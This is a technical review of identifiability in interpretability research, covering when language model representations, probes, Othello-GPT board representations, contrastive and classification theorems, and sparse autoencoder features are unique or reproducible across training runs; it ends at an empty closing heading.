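Linear identifiability does not single out any direction, even when two networks make identical predictions. In the weather example, rain against sun and rain against snow are equally good first coordinates, and so are infinitely many others. A direction may therefore blend several concepts, which makes it unreliable for steering. The theorem also does not show that any coordinate matches a factor in the world, because it compares two networks with each other and assumes nothing about how the text was produced.

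Further assumptions could reduce the ambiguity. Nelson and colleagues prove that if representations agree up to a linear map, applying ICA to each leaves only the order and signs of the coordinates undetermined, up to a small error. The proof assumes the usual conditions for ICA to have a unique solution. For the two Pythia runs, ICA reduced the distance from 0.219 to 0.202, which is 25% of the improvement from the best rigid map. For one pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input, the figure was 59%. Even partial success is notable because ICA needs no knowledge of how the two networks correspond, but most of the ambiguity in the language model remained.

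### Earlier layers

The theorem applies only to the last representation, because the softmax depends on it through a dot product, while earlier representations pass through further nonlinear layers. Two networks could compute the same f(x) in different ways, just as many circuits could compute XOR in the small network that Méloux and colleagues examined.

Even linear networks can produce the same output from different hidden representations, because a later layer can undo an invertible change to an earlier one, as in the remixed autoencoder. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) traces a continuous path through the weights of such a network, along which the hidden representations change but the output doesn't. The solutions differ in their sensitivity to noise and in how easily a linear decoder can read their hidden layers.

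Nonlinear layers can reduce the ambiguity. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero. Each unit bends the network's function where its input crosses zero, and the pattern of bends contains information about the weights. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) gives conditions under which the function determines the earlier layers up to permutation and positive scaling. This leaves much less ambiguity than a linear map would, but the result concerns plain ReLU networks and requires the exact function over a continuous region of inputs. Language models have a different architecture, and their inputs are discrete strings of tokens.

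Nelson and colleagues take another approach, which covers the inner layers of many kinds of network. Suppose two networks have the same outputs, and in each the layers after a certain point preserve distances. The distance between two inputs' representations at that point then equals the distance between their outputs, so it is the same in both networks. Because these distances match, the two networks' representations can differ only by a rigid map, meaning a rotation, a reflection or a shift.

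Real layers distort distances somewhat. If they stretch or shrink small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, the inner representations agree up to a rigid map with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). The square root is already 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1, so the error grows quickly at first. Nelson and colleagues varied how much the decoder could distort distances in autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, and less distortion made the codes from different runs more alike.

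They acknowledge that the condition is hard to test in practice. It is also demanding for a language model, because it fails whenever later layers discard a difference between two texts. For example, a middle layer might record which of two synonyms the text used, even if the choice has no effect on the predicted next word. Another network could record that detail differently, or not at all, and still make the same prediction.

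## Do activations reveal the world's variables or the network's own?

Suppose someone writes a film review, and a language model reads part of it and predicts the next word. This forms a chain:

c → x → a → y.

The world variables c, such as the writer's opinion and the film's genre, help generate the text x. The network converts x into activations a, then uses those to compute its output y, a probability for each possible next word. A researcher studying the activations may want to recover c, for instance by finding where they encode the writer's opinion. Or the researcher may want to recover the network's own variables, the quantities it uses to compute y from x.

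These two aims require different evidence. Nobody can write down the function that turns a writer's opinion c into a review x, so to check a claim about c, a researcher needs labels, such as readers' judgements of the opinion, or artificial data with a known generator. The steps from x to the network's output y are in the weights, and a computer can repeat them exactly. But the network's own variables have no labels, so the researcher must decide which summary of the computation is correct.

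Researchers can also intervene more easily on the network's variables than on the world's. They can overwrite activations, but they can seldom change a writer's opinion without changing anything else about the review. Activation patching is therefore the usual test of whether a network uses some quantity, since a probe shows only that the information is present.

### Where the two kinds of variable come apart

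Activations can encode a concept in a form that the network doesn't use. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial languages with known rules. One language consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, such as "+ 3 5". Two more expressions must follow "+", and one more must follow "+ 3".

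An SAE trained on the activations had a feature that was active exactly when one more expression was needed. Menon and colleagues fixed this feature at its maximum, at zero and at minus its maximum while the network completed unfinished sequences. If the network had used the feature to decide when to stop, it should sometimes have added only one expression to a sequence that needed four more. It added four at every setting. A feature for adjectives, in a network trained on a small fragment of English, also had no visible effect on the output.

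The network generated valid sequences more than 99% of the time, so it probably tracks the count in some form. Other SAE features may carry the same information. The experiment is therefore evidence against this feature being the network's own variable, but the count itself may still be one.

The reverse can happen as well, when a network computes something that has no counterpart in the process behind the data. Suppose the data are pairs of hours, p and q, with their sum on a clock face, so that 9 and 5 give 2. A network could convert the hours into the angles α = 30°·p and β = 30°·q and use the identity

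cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

The product cos α cos β would then be one of the network's own variables. The process that generated the data only added two numbers and subtracted 12 when necessary, so a complete list of that process's variables would not include this product.

### The board inside an Othello network

Researchers have run both kinds of test using Othello, a board game whose world variables are known. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-tile board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

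In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games of Othello. The network learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, without seeing a board. Its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of cases. When they trained a network without any games that began with one particular opening move, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the performance.

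Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of tiles, but the best nonlinear probe was wrong on 1.7%. On an untrained network, nonlinear probes were wrong on at least 25%, so the accuracy didn't come from the probe alone. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

To test whether the network uses this representation, they adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a board with one tile changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

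A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) revised the conclusion about nonlinearity. Its linear probes classified each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, with up to 99.6% accuracy on the same network. Linear probes for black and white reached only 75%.

Algebra explains the difference. Let b be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 otherwise, and let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then b = m·t. If the activations encode m and t in separate directions, a linear probe for colour would have to compute their product as a weighted sum. This is the XOR problem, which a small nonlinear probe can solve but no linear function can. A linear probe could still recognise the empty tiles, about 53% of the total, and guess the colours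 of the rest. It would then be right about 76% of the time, close to the accuracy that Nanda and colleagues measured.

They also edited the board by adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They take this as confirmation that the directions match how the network uses them. But when the player to move is fixed, turning a black disc white also turns "mine" into "yours" or the reverse. The earlier method, based on black and white, aimed at the same altered boards and did almost as well, with 0.12 errors. The edits therefore show that the network uses the board, but not whether it describes the discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours".

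Other evidence favours "mine" and "yours". Some attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier moves, attend only to every second move, and so to one player's moves. A more direct test would change the network's late-layer record of whose turn it is. The predicted moves should change if the network uses black and white, but not if it uses "mine" and "yours".

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates the board and then works out the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that this order often doesn't hold late in the game. From about move 30, the correct set of moves appeared increasingly often in an earlier layer than the complete board. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the tiles to be correct, or only the tiles that make a move legal.

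Editing the network's representation of the board after move 30 still reduced the average number of errors, from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore uses this representation late in the game, but it probably also has a shorter way to find the legal moves, perhaps because most empty tiles are legal moves by then. An accurate probe for the board would not have revealed this second method.

The network also can't compute the board by applying the game's rules one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, to do this. This network has eight layers, so it must use some other method, whose intermediate quantities need not match any step of the game.

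### Contrastive learning

Nobody has a complete list of the world variables behind photographs or ordinary text, so probes can't be trained for all of them. Several theorems instead give conditions under which training makes a network encode these variables. They go further than the linear identifiability results of Roeder and colleagues, which relate two networks to each other but not to the world.

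*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that learn from pairs of related inputs, such as two altered versions of one photograph. Training gives related inputs similar representations and unrelated inputs different ones.

The theorem assumes that the world variables c form a point on a sphere of radius one, with every point equally likely. The related input has variables c′, whose probability density given c is proportional to exp(κ c·c′), so a larger κ tends to put c′ closer to c. The mixing function must send different points to different inputs.

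Let h(c) be the network's representation of an input generated from c, also on a sphere. With unlimited data and unlimited unrelated examples for comparison, the loss is lowest when the network's implied density for pairs, proportional to exp(h(c)·h(c′)/τ), equals the true one. The number τ is a setting of the loss. The two densities are equal when

h(c)·h(c′) = τκ c·c′ for every pair.

Dot products determine lengths and angles, so h can only rotate or reflect the sphere and change its size. Without pairs, a network could also twist the sphere, much as the radius-dependent rotation twists the plane. The pairs rule this out because the twist changes the distances between related points.

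Different assumptions remove the remaining rotation. Suppose the variables lie in a box, and the density of related points decreases with the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. This sum is 1 for the points (0, 0) and (1, 0), but about 1.41 after a 45-degree rotation. A network trained with this sum as its distance recovers the variables up to permutation, sign and scale.

In simulations with ten variables, a linear map from the learned representation explained 99.4% of the variance in the true variables when the first theorem's assumptions held, and at least 98% in several cases where they did not. Recovering the individual variables was less robust. The mean correlation was above 98% when the assumptions held, but fell to between 44% and 60% when the model's latent space was unbounded and either the true or the assumed density was Gaussian. Gaussian densities are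 unchanged by rotation, so the pairs no longer determine the axes.

### Classification

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, extended this approach to ordinary classifiers. They again put the world variables on a sphere. Each class k has a vector v_k, and its members cluster around that vector with density proportional to exp(κ v_k·c). If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of class k against class 0 as

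κ(v_k − v₀)·c.

A classifier with a softmax output gives class k log-odds of (w_k − w₀)·h(c) relative to class 0, where w_k is the vector of final-layer weights for class k. At the lowest possible loss, this expression equals the one for the true log-odds for every class, so the argument for two language models applies, with the world in place of the second model. If the differences between the class vectors span the whole space, c is a linear function of h(c). If the representation also has as many dimensions as there are world variables, that function is invertible.

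In simulations with five variables and 100 classes, a linear map explained 99.8% of the variance. It explained 82.1% with 20 variables and 65.5% when the members of each class were packed very tightly. The theorem covers all these cases, so the lower scores must come from finite data or imperfect training.

Reizinger and colleagues also trained image classifiers on standard disentanglement data sets. A network trained to recognise the category of a rendered object also encoded its size. A linear map could predict the size from the network's activations with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.21 from the pixels. On photographs of a robot arm, the correlations for two position variables were 0.83 and 0.71.

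The theorem does not explain all these results. In the dSprites data, for example, every shape appears at every position, so the label "heart" contains no information about position. An ideal classifier could discard position, because the class vectors do not differ in that direction, but the trained network encoded it with a correlation of 0.99. Position was already easy to read from the pixels, with a correlation of 0.92, and the network apparently just preserved it. Networks can therefore encode more about the world than their training objective requires, which is another reason not to assume that they use whatever a probe can find.

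### Next-token prediction

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, derive a similar result for language models. Let y now be the next token. In their model, discrete concepts c generate both the text x and the token y, and once c is known, x gives no further information about y. Bayes' rule then gives, for every combination of concepts c,

log p(y | x) = log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y).

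They average this equation over c, weighting each combination by p(c | y), and subtract the same equation for a pivot token y₀. The left side becomes the log-odds of y against y₀, which in a language model that predicts perfectly equals f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). If the tokens meet the diversity condition described earlier, the equations can be solved for the text's embedding f(x):

f(x) = A log p(c | x) + b + error.

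Here log p(c | x) is a list with one entry for each combination of concepts, and A and b are the same for every text. The error comes from the terms log p(c | x, y).

Liu and colleagues show that the error vanishes in a limit that requires three conditions. The text and the next token must together make one combination of concepts almost certain, with probability 1 − ε. The tokens in the diversity condition must imply nearly the same distribution of concepts, and the difference must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|. Changing the token must also have little effect on log p(c | x, y).

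The second condition is a severe restriction. Suppose the only concept is whether a text is in French or English, with both equally common. The next token is "oui" or "yes", and the matching word has a probability of 0.9. As the text makes French more certain, the two kinds of log-odds separate:

| Probability that the text is French | Log-odds of French against English | Log-odds of "oui" against "yes" |
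|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 2.2 |

The log-odds of French grow without limit, but the log-odds of "oui" never exceed 2.2. A one-dimensional embedding that predicts perfectly must be proportional to the log-odds of "oui", so it cannot be a linear function of the log-probabilities of the languages.

The theorem excludes this example because "oui" and "yes" reveal too much about the language. But if two tokens reveal almost nothing about the concepts, then by Bayes' rule the concepts have almost no effect on the odds between those tokens, except in rare cases. The log-odds between the tokens would then be nearly the same for most texts, and those log-odds determine the embedding. It is therefore hard for an embedding to satisfy the theorem's condition and still usefully encode the concepts.

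Even with an exact formula, a researcher generally could not recover the concept probabilities from the embedding. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, more than the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2. The matrix A then has no inverse, so different concept probabilities can have the same embedding.

Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on language models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families. For each of 27 yes-or-no concepts, they took pairs of words that differ only in that concept. They computed the difference between the paired words' embeddings and trained a linear classifier to separate the words. Each classifier lined up with its own concept's difference vector and much less with the others, as the theorem predicts.

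This is weak support, because many other accounts predict the same pattern. A standard linear classifier trained on two points has weights parallel to the difference between them, whatever produced the points. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. The test shows that the 27 concepts have largely separate directions, but not that the embeddings are linear in log-probabilities.

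### Concepts as flat regions

A researcher may care about only a few concepts. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, assume that data have an underlying representation z in which each simple concept is a direction w. For images, w·z might be the redness of an object. All inputs with the same value b of the concept satisfy w·z = b, so their representations lie in an affine subspace, a flat region that need not pass through the origin.

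The researcher starts with a general data set and makes others by filtering it, for instance by keeping images of dark red objects. The filter is noisy, with Gaussian errors of variance σ². If p(z) is the original density, the density after filtering for the value b satisfies

log p_b(z) − log p(z) = −(b − w·z)²/(2σ²) + a constant.

As in the iVAE proof, the subtraction removes everything the data sets share, so what remains depends only on the concept. With enough filtered data sets, the researcher can recover each concept's value up to order, scale and a shift. This requires that the concept directions are linearly independent, that the filters vary enough, and that for every two concepts, some data set is filtered for the first but not the second.

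Typically, n + 2 data sets, including the unfiltered one, are enough to recover n concepts. For five concepts in a representation with 1,000 dimensions, that would be seven data sets, whereas recovering everything would take about 1,000 under most theorems in causal representation learning. In simulations with two to four concepts, a linear map from the learned values explained 94% to 99% of the variance in the true values.

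Rajendran and colleagues also applied their framework to truthfulness in LLaMA, a seven-billion-parameter language model. They modified its activations using differences between true and false answers to the same questions, giving more weight to questions similar to the current one. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for an earlier method. But the intervention also made the model's ordinary predictions worse, raising its average loss from 2.16 to 2.61.

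This experiment does not test the theorem. Rajendran and colleagues assume that LLaMA has already learned a suitable representation, since its training data are diverse. But the theorem applies to a researcher who compares separately filtered data sets, not to a network trained to predict the next token.

### Does real text meet the assumptions?

A direct check would require knowing the true variables behind real data. Zimmermann and colleagues call these variables inaccessible for natural images, and Liu and colleagues say that collecting them all for text is difficult. Even without that check, some of the assumptions are implausible.

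The classification theorem could in principle apply to language models, with each possible next token as a class. The texts before each token would then have to cluster around that token's vector, and equally tightly for every token. But "Francisco" nearly always follows "San", while "the" follows texts of almost every kind. Tokens also differ enormously in frequency.

Liu and colleagues assume that the text affects the next token only through the concepts. But a language model needs the exact earlier words to finish a quotation or repeat a telephone number. The concepts would therefore have to include every such detail, and most of them would no longer be the interpretable categories that the theorem is meant to explain.

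Several of the theorems also require each input to have only one possible set of values for the world variables. Liu and colleagues relax this requirement because a writer's intent and tone may not be evident from the text. For example, "This is amazing!" may be sincere or sarcastic. However, the error in their result approaches zero only as this ambiguity does.

Rajendran and colleagues rely on filtered data, but real collections differ in many ways at once. Legal documents, for example, differ from general text in vocabulary, length, formality and date. The theorem can handle several concepts in one data set, but the researcher must list every concept that distinguishes the collections, and each one increases the number of data sets required.

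Language models may still represent the world linearly when the theorems' assumptions fail. In simulations by Reizinger and colleagues, a linear map still explained at least 85% of the variance when the clusters did not have the assumed shape. Probes on real networks also find many concepts, but the theorems can't yet guarantee that a particular concept will be among them.

### From the world to the network's computation

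A theorem about the world's variables would not determine the network's own variables, even if every assumption held. Its conclusion, h(c) = Ac, relates the start of a computation to one later result, and different steps can lead to the same result. For example, one network might add hours on a clock using angles and another might use a table of stored answers, but both could represent the result in the same way.

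The conclusion can also hold for activations that have no effect on the network's output. Suppose an engineer adds units to a middle layer that copy the writer's opinion exactly, and sets all their outgoing weights to zero. A probe on these units would be perfectly accurate, but patching them would never change a prediction.

The last layer is a limited exception. Its embedding feeds directly into the softmax, so if the diversity condition holds, every change in the embedding alters the odds between some tokens. Moving the embedding along the direction for the writer's opinion will therefore affect the prediction. But so will moving it along any other direction, including an arbitrary blend of opinion and genre, so the effect is not evidence that the network computed the opinion as a separate intermediate quantity.

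## Are the features of a sparse autoencoder unique?

An SAE approximates an activation vector h by Dz, the product of its dictionary D and a sparse code z. The dictionary has more features than h has coordinates, so infinitely many codes would fit h equally well without a limit on the number of active features. This limit on active features differs from mechanism sparsity, which limits the causal links between variables.

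Even when the dictionary is known, one activation vector could have two sparse codes. When only the activations are known, more than one dictionary could fit them equally well.

### Codes for a known dictionary

Suppose every feature has length one and at most k features are active. If z and z′ are two codes for the same h, their difference v has at most 2k nonzero entries, and Dv = 0. Codes are therefore unique for every h exactly when every set of 2k features is linearly independent. The size of the smallest linearly dependent set of features is called the spark, so the condition is that the spark exceeds 2k.

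Computing the spark of a large dictionary would take far too long, but a simpler quantity also gives a guarantee. The coherence μ is the largest absolute dot product between two different features, and codes are unique if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

For μ = 0.1, the right side is 5.5, so the condition allows up to five active features. *The Sparsity Gap* (2010) credits the result to Donoho and Huo for dictionaries made of two orthonormal bases, and to Gribonval and Nielsen for all dictionaries.

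The proof looks at the largest entry of v, called vᵢ. Taking the dot product of Dv = 0 with feature i gives

vᵢ = −Σⱼ vⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ), with j running over the other features.

The sum has at most 2k − 1 nonzero terms, and none is larger than μ|vᵢ| in absolute value. The terms can add up to vᵢ only if (2k − 1)μ is at least 1, which is false when k is below the limit.

This guarantee is too weak for typical SAEs. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 features on 768-dimensional activations, with 40 features active at a time. Among 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.0325, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active features, even for the best possible dictionary of this size.

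However, the coherence condition covers the worst case. *The Sparsity Gap* describes a result for random sets of features, where a second, equally sparse code is unlikely even when k is nearly proportional to the number of dimensions. This is only partly reassuring for language models, because the features active in a text are not random. Related concepts tend to occur together, and their directions may be similar.

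SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly, so a useful guarantee has to tolerate errors. The restricted isometry property requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z, which means that every small set of features is nearly orthogonal. Suppose it holds for all vectors with up to 2k nonzero entries, and two k-sparse codes both reconstruct h to within a distance ε. Their reconstructions are then at most 2ε apart, so the codes are at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) apart. This is about 2.2ε for δ = 0.19, but 20ε for δ = 0.99.

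### When the dictionary is unknown

When the dictionary is unknown, we can recover it at best up to permutation and scaling, and whether we can do so depends on which features occur together. Suppose k = 2 and features a and b are always active together, with strengths that vary freely. The activations then fill a plane, and any two different directions in that plane would explain them. If a also occurs with a third feature c, the activations fill a second plane, and the two planes meet only along the direction of a. Lee and colleagues used the same kind of intersection to identify variables from interventions.

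A rival dictionary might still represent different points in one plane with different pairs of features. But it has only a finite number of pairs, so with enough points, at least two points must use the same pair. If those two points are not on the same line through the origin, they determine the plane, so the rival's pair must span it too.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved a theorem based on this idea in 2006. The dictionary is unique if its spark exceeds 2k, every possible set of k features occurs in at least k + 1 examples, and the examples have no accidental alignments. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011), Hillar and Sommer worked out how many examples guarantee uniqueness under various assumptions. In one version, with m features, a suitable collection of k·C(m, k)² examples is enough for every dictionary that satisfies the spark condition,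 where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m features. For 16 features and k = 3, there are 560 sets, and the formula gives 940,800 examples.

Fewer examples are usually enough. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, say that exponentially many examples may be needed to be certain of success. But in their simulations of small cases, the probability of success approached one after a small fraction of that number.

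These theorems compare dictionaries with the same number of features and the same k. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) also considers rival dictionaries of other sizes. If a well-behaved dictionary fits the activations exactly and every set of k features occurs with enough variety, no well-behaved rival can fit the activations with fewer active features per input. A smaller rival must use at least 2k features on some input.

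### Why trained SAEs fall outside the theorems

For 4,096 features and k = 40, there are more than 10⁹⁶ possible sets of active features. Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million activation vectors, and no amount of text would contain every set. The theorems also assume that the activations are k-sparse combinations of m features, but researchers choose m and k without knowing whether any values make this true.

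The theorems describe dictionaries that fit the data, but training may not find one. Paulo and Belrose point out that the SAE loss has many local optima, so a run can stop at one of them. Finding the best sparse code is also computationally hard. The encoder is usually a single matrix multiplication followed by a rule that removes small coefficients, so it may miss the right code even when that code is unique.

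Most SAEs also allow only positive coefficients, so they often learn pairs of opposite directions, one for each sign. Such a dictionary has coherence close to 1, which lowers the limit on k to about 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest coefficients. They argue that training pushes these SAEs towards the conditions of Hillar and Sommer's theorem. In a simulation with 8 activations, 16 features and 3 active at a time, a TopK SAE's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. They used 50,000 examples, about 5% of the number in the formula. But the SAE had the correct number of features and the correct k, and nobody knows these values for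 a language model.

### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Nelson and colleagues prove this by constructing a dictionary for which any k-sparse encoder has an equally accurate rival that activates different features. A version for k = 2 has the directions

(1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5.

The activation (3, 3) is 3 times the first direction plus 3 times the second, but it is also √5 times the third plus √5 times the fourth. Two SAEs could therefore share this dictionary and still have no active feature in common on this input.

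The theorem only shows that such dictionaries exist. Its construction puts all the features in a k-dimensional space, where they are far more crowded than they are likely to be in a trained dictionary. Experiments are needed to determine whether real codes are unstable.

Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs with small enough reconstruction errors have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, under certain conditions. The first is a weaker form of the restricted isometry property, which requires near-isometry only for sets formed by combining the features active on two actual inputs, rather than for every possible set of features. Each feature must also appear in two active sets that have nothing else in common, every two features must sometimes appear in separate sets, and the strengths within each set must vary enough. While checking the proof in Lean, a language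 in which a computer verifies each step, they found that their original assumption about varying strengths was too weak and replaced it.

The required error is very small. For activations of length one and k = 40, the bound in the proof is below 0.7% of that length even in the most favourable case. Their SAEs on Pythia-160M had errors of roughly 40%, so the theorem does not apply to them. It does suggest three changes to the design, which Nelson and colleagues added one after another:

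- Coefficients can be negative, and the SAE keeps the k largest in absolute value. One feature can then replace a pair of opposites.
- A penalty pushes sets of features that are likely to be active together towards orthogonality.
- The encoder refines its code in five steps.

Each version was trained several times and the results were compared. The overlap in the table below is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either, averaged over inputs.

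| Version | Overlap, synthetic data | Overlap, Pythia | Similarity of dictionaries, Pythia | Squared error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

On the synthetic data, the five-step encoder made the codes almost perfectly stable. The simple encoder had been limiting their stability, because a standard sparse-coding algorithm using the second version's dictionaries already reached an overlap of 0.914.

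Most of the improvement on Pythia came from negative coefficients, which raised the overlap from about 23 of 40 features to about 31. The penalty reduced the overlap on Pythia but raised it from 0.524 to 0.585 on an image model, DINOv2. The five-step encoder had the lowest error on both networks and the least stable codes. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability comes mainly from optimisation, but say the SAEs may also be too small to represent the activations well.

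### How many features recur across runs?

Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30% for Llama 3 8B comes from a strict matching rule. They pair the features of two SAEs one to one, once by the encoder directions that detect them and once by the decoder directions that reconstruct the activation. A feature counts as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this rule, 42% of features were shared between SAEs with about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M. When they compared nine runs, about 35% of the features in a run appeared in none of the other eight.

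Many of these unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated description predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10, so an interpretable feature found in one run can be missing from another.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues instead report an average similarity of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations. They match only the decoder directions and average the similarity over all pairs, with no threshold. An average of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.80, or that 60% of the pairs are identical and the rest have a similarity of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, the shared fraction would be 100% in the first case and 60% in the second.

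Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared across runs. They counted a feature as present in another run if any decoder direction in that run had a similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

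The most comparable figures are thus 75% for Gerasimov and colleagues and 42% for Paulo and Belrose. Both groups found that pairing features one-to-one gave much the same result as choosing the nearest feature, so the main difference between their matching rules is the encoder requirement. That requirement may not explain the whole gap, because the models and dictionary sizes also differ.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied both kinds of rule to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. They found that 48% of features had a match by nearest decoder direction, but only 1.7% met Paulo and Belrose's criterion. The appropriate rule depends on how the features are used. Steering a model by adding a decoder direction requires that direction to be stable, while detecting concepts requires the encoder to be stable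 too.

The shared fraction also depends on how many features are active. When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to SAEs for a small Pythia model, the strictly shared fraction of active features rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in one setting the penalty also reduced the number of active features from 16,384 to about 1,700. The number of shared features would therefore have risen much less than the fraction did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

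Greater agreement can also come with lower accuracy. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, only 0.3% of features were unstable in SAEs with an older design, which penalises the total size of the coefficients. But at a similar sparsity, these SAEs explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs.

### Reproducible subspaces

The unstable features in GPT-2 were not simply noise. Many responded to fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable features more often responded to phrases such as "no longer". The unstable features of each run also lay mostly in a subspace that closely matched those of other runs, so the SAEs covered the same region of activation space but divided it into features differently.

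Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic model, mentioned earlier, shows how this can happen. Of its 100 true features, 80 pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This fits the classical theory, whose uniqueness condition requires a spark above 16 when eight features are active. This dictionary's spark is at most 3, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

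The experiment does not prove that all unstable features in GPT-2 have this origin. But longer training did not remove them, and the unstable fraction levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Atomic features

If a unique dictionary exists, SAEs of different sizes should find some of the same features. Peng and colleagues call the features of such a dictionary atomic, and prove that an SAE too small to represent them all still recovers the most common ones. The SAE is guaranteed to recover a feature if the feature's frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the features too rare to fit in the SAE. The proof assumes that the SAE uses the correct k (the number of features active on each input), that its loss is close to the lowest possible, and that no feature occurs only when another does.

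They tested this on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, the shared portion was never more than 15%.

The theorem does not predict the size of this persistence. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the number of features the theorem guarantees grows only as the square root of the dictionary size. For a dictionary of 4,096 features, the guaranteed number is 64 times an unknown constant. A different theory, in which common patterns are easier to learn, could make the same qualitative prediction.

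Hierarchies are a further difficulty, since every text about jazz is also about music. If a₁ is the direction for music and a₂ the direction for jazz, with strengths z₁ and z₂, then for any positive λ,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁).

The features on the right are active on exactly the same texts as those on the left, but the jazz direction is different, and steering along it would also reduce the music component. Peng and colleagues can therefore guarantee only that an SAE finds when each feature is active. The same ambiguity affected months and full dates in the temporal model of Song, Sun and colleagues.

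### Complete or sparse codes

The atomic theory starts from the activations, whereas *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) starts from world variables. It considers classification tasks in which the correct label probabilities are a softmax of linear functions of these variables. If the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are independent combinations of these variables that affect the labels, the part of the representation that the classifier uses is a linear function of the variables, as in the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues. With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear, and the guarantee fails.

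They then give two ways to separate the individual variables. One applies to a complete code, in which the network has exactly one unit for each variable. If activations cannot be negative and training favours small activations, each unit encodes a single variable, given some assumptions about how the variables are distributed.

In a sparse code, the labels depend on many variables only through a smaller number of linear combinations. If at most k variables are active at once and any 2k columns of the matrix of these combinations are linearly independent (a spark above 2k), the network's representation preserves enough information to recover every variable.

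In their simulations, the true variables were harder to recover when the dictionary was unknown. A sparse decoder trained with access to those variables recovered them almost perfectly. Dictionary learning without that access reached a mean correlation of about 0.86 when only one variable was active at a time, and did worse when more were active. Zhou and Klindt acknowledge that whether real data have a true sparse generator may be a philosophical question that data cannot settle.

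### Agreement and truth

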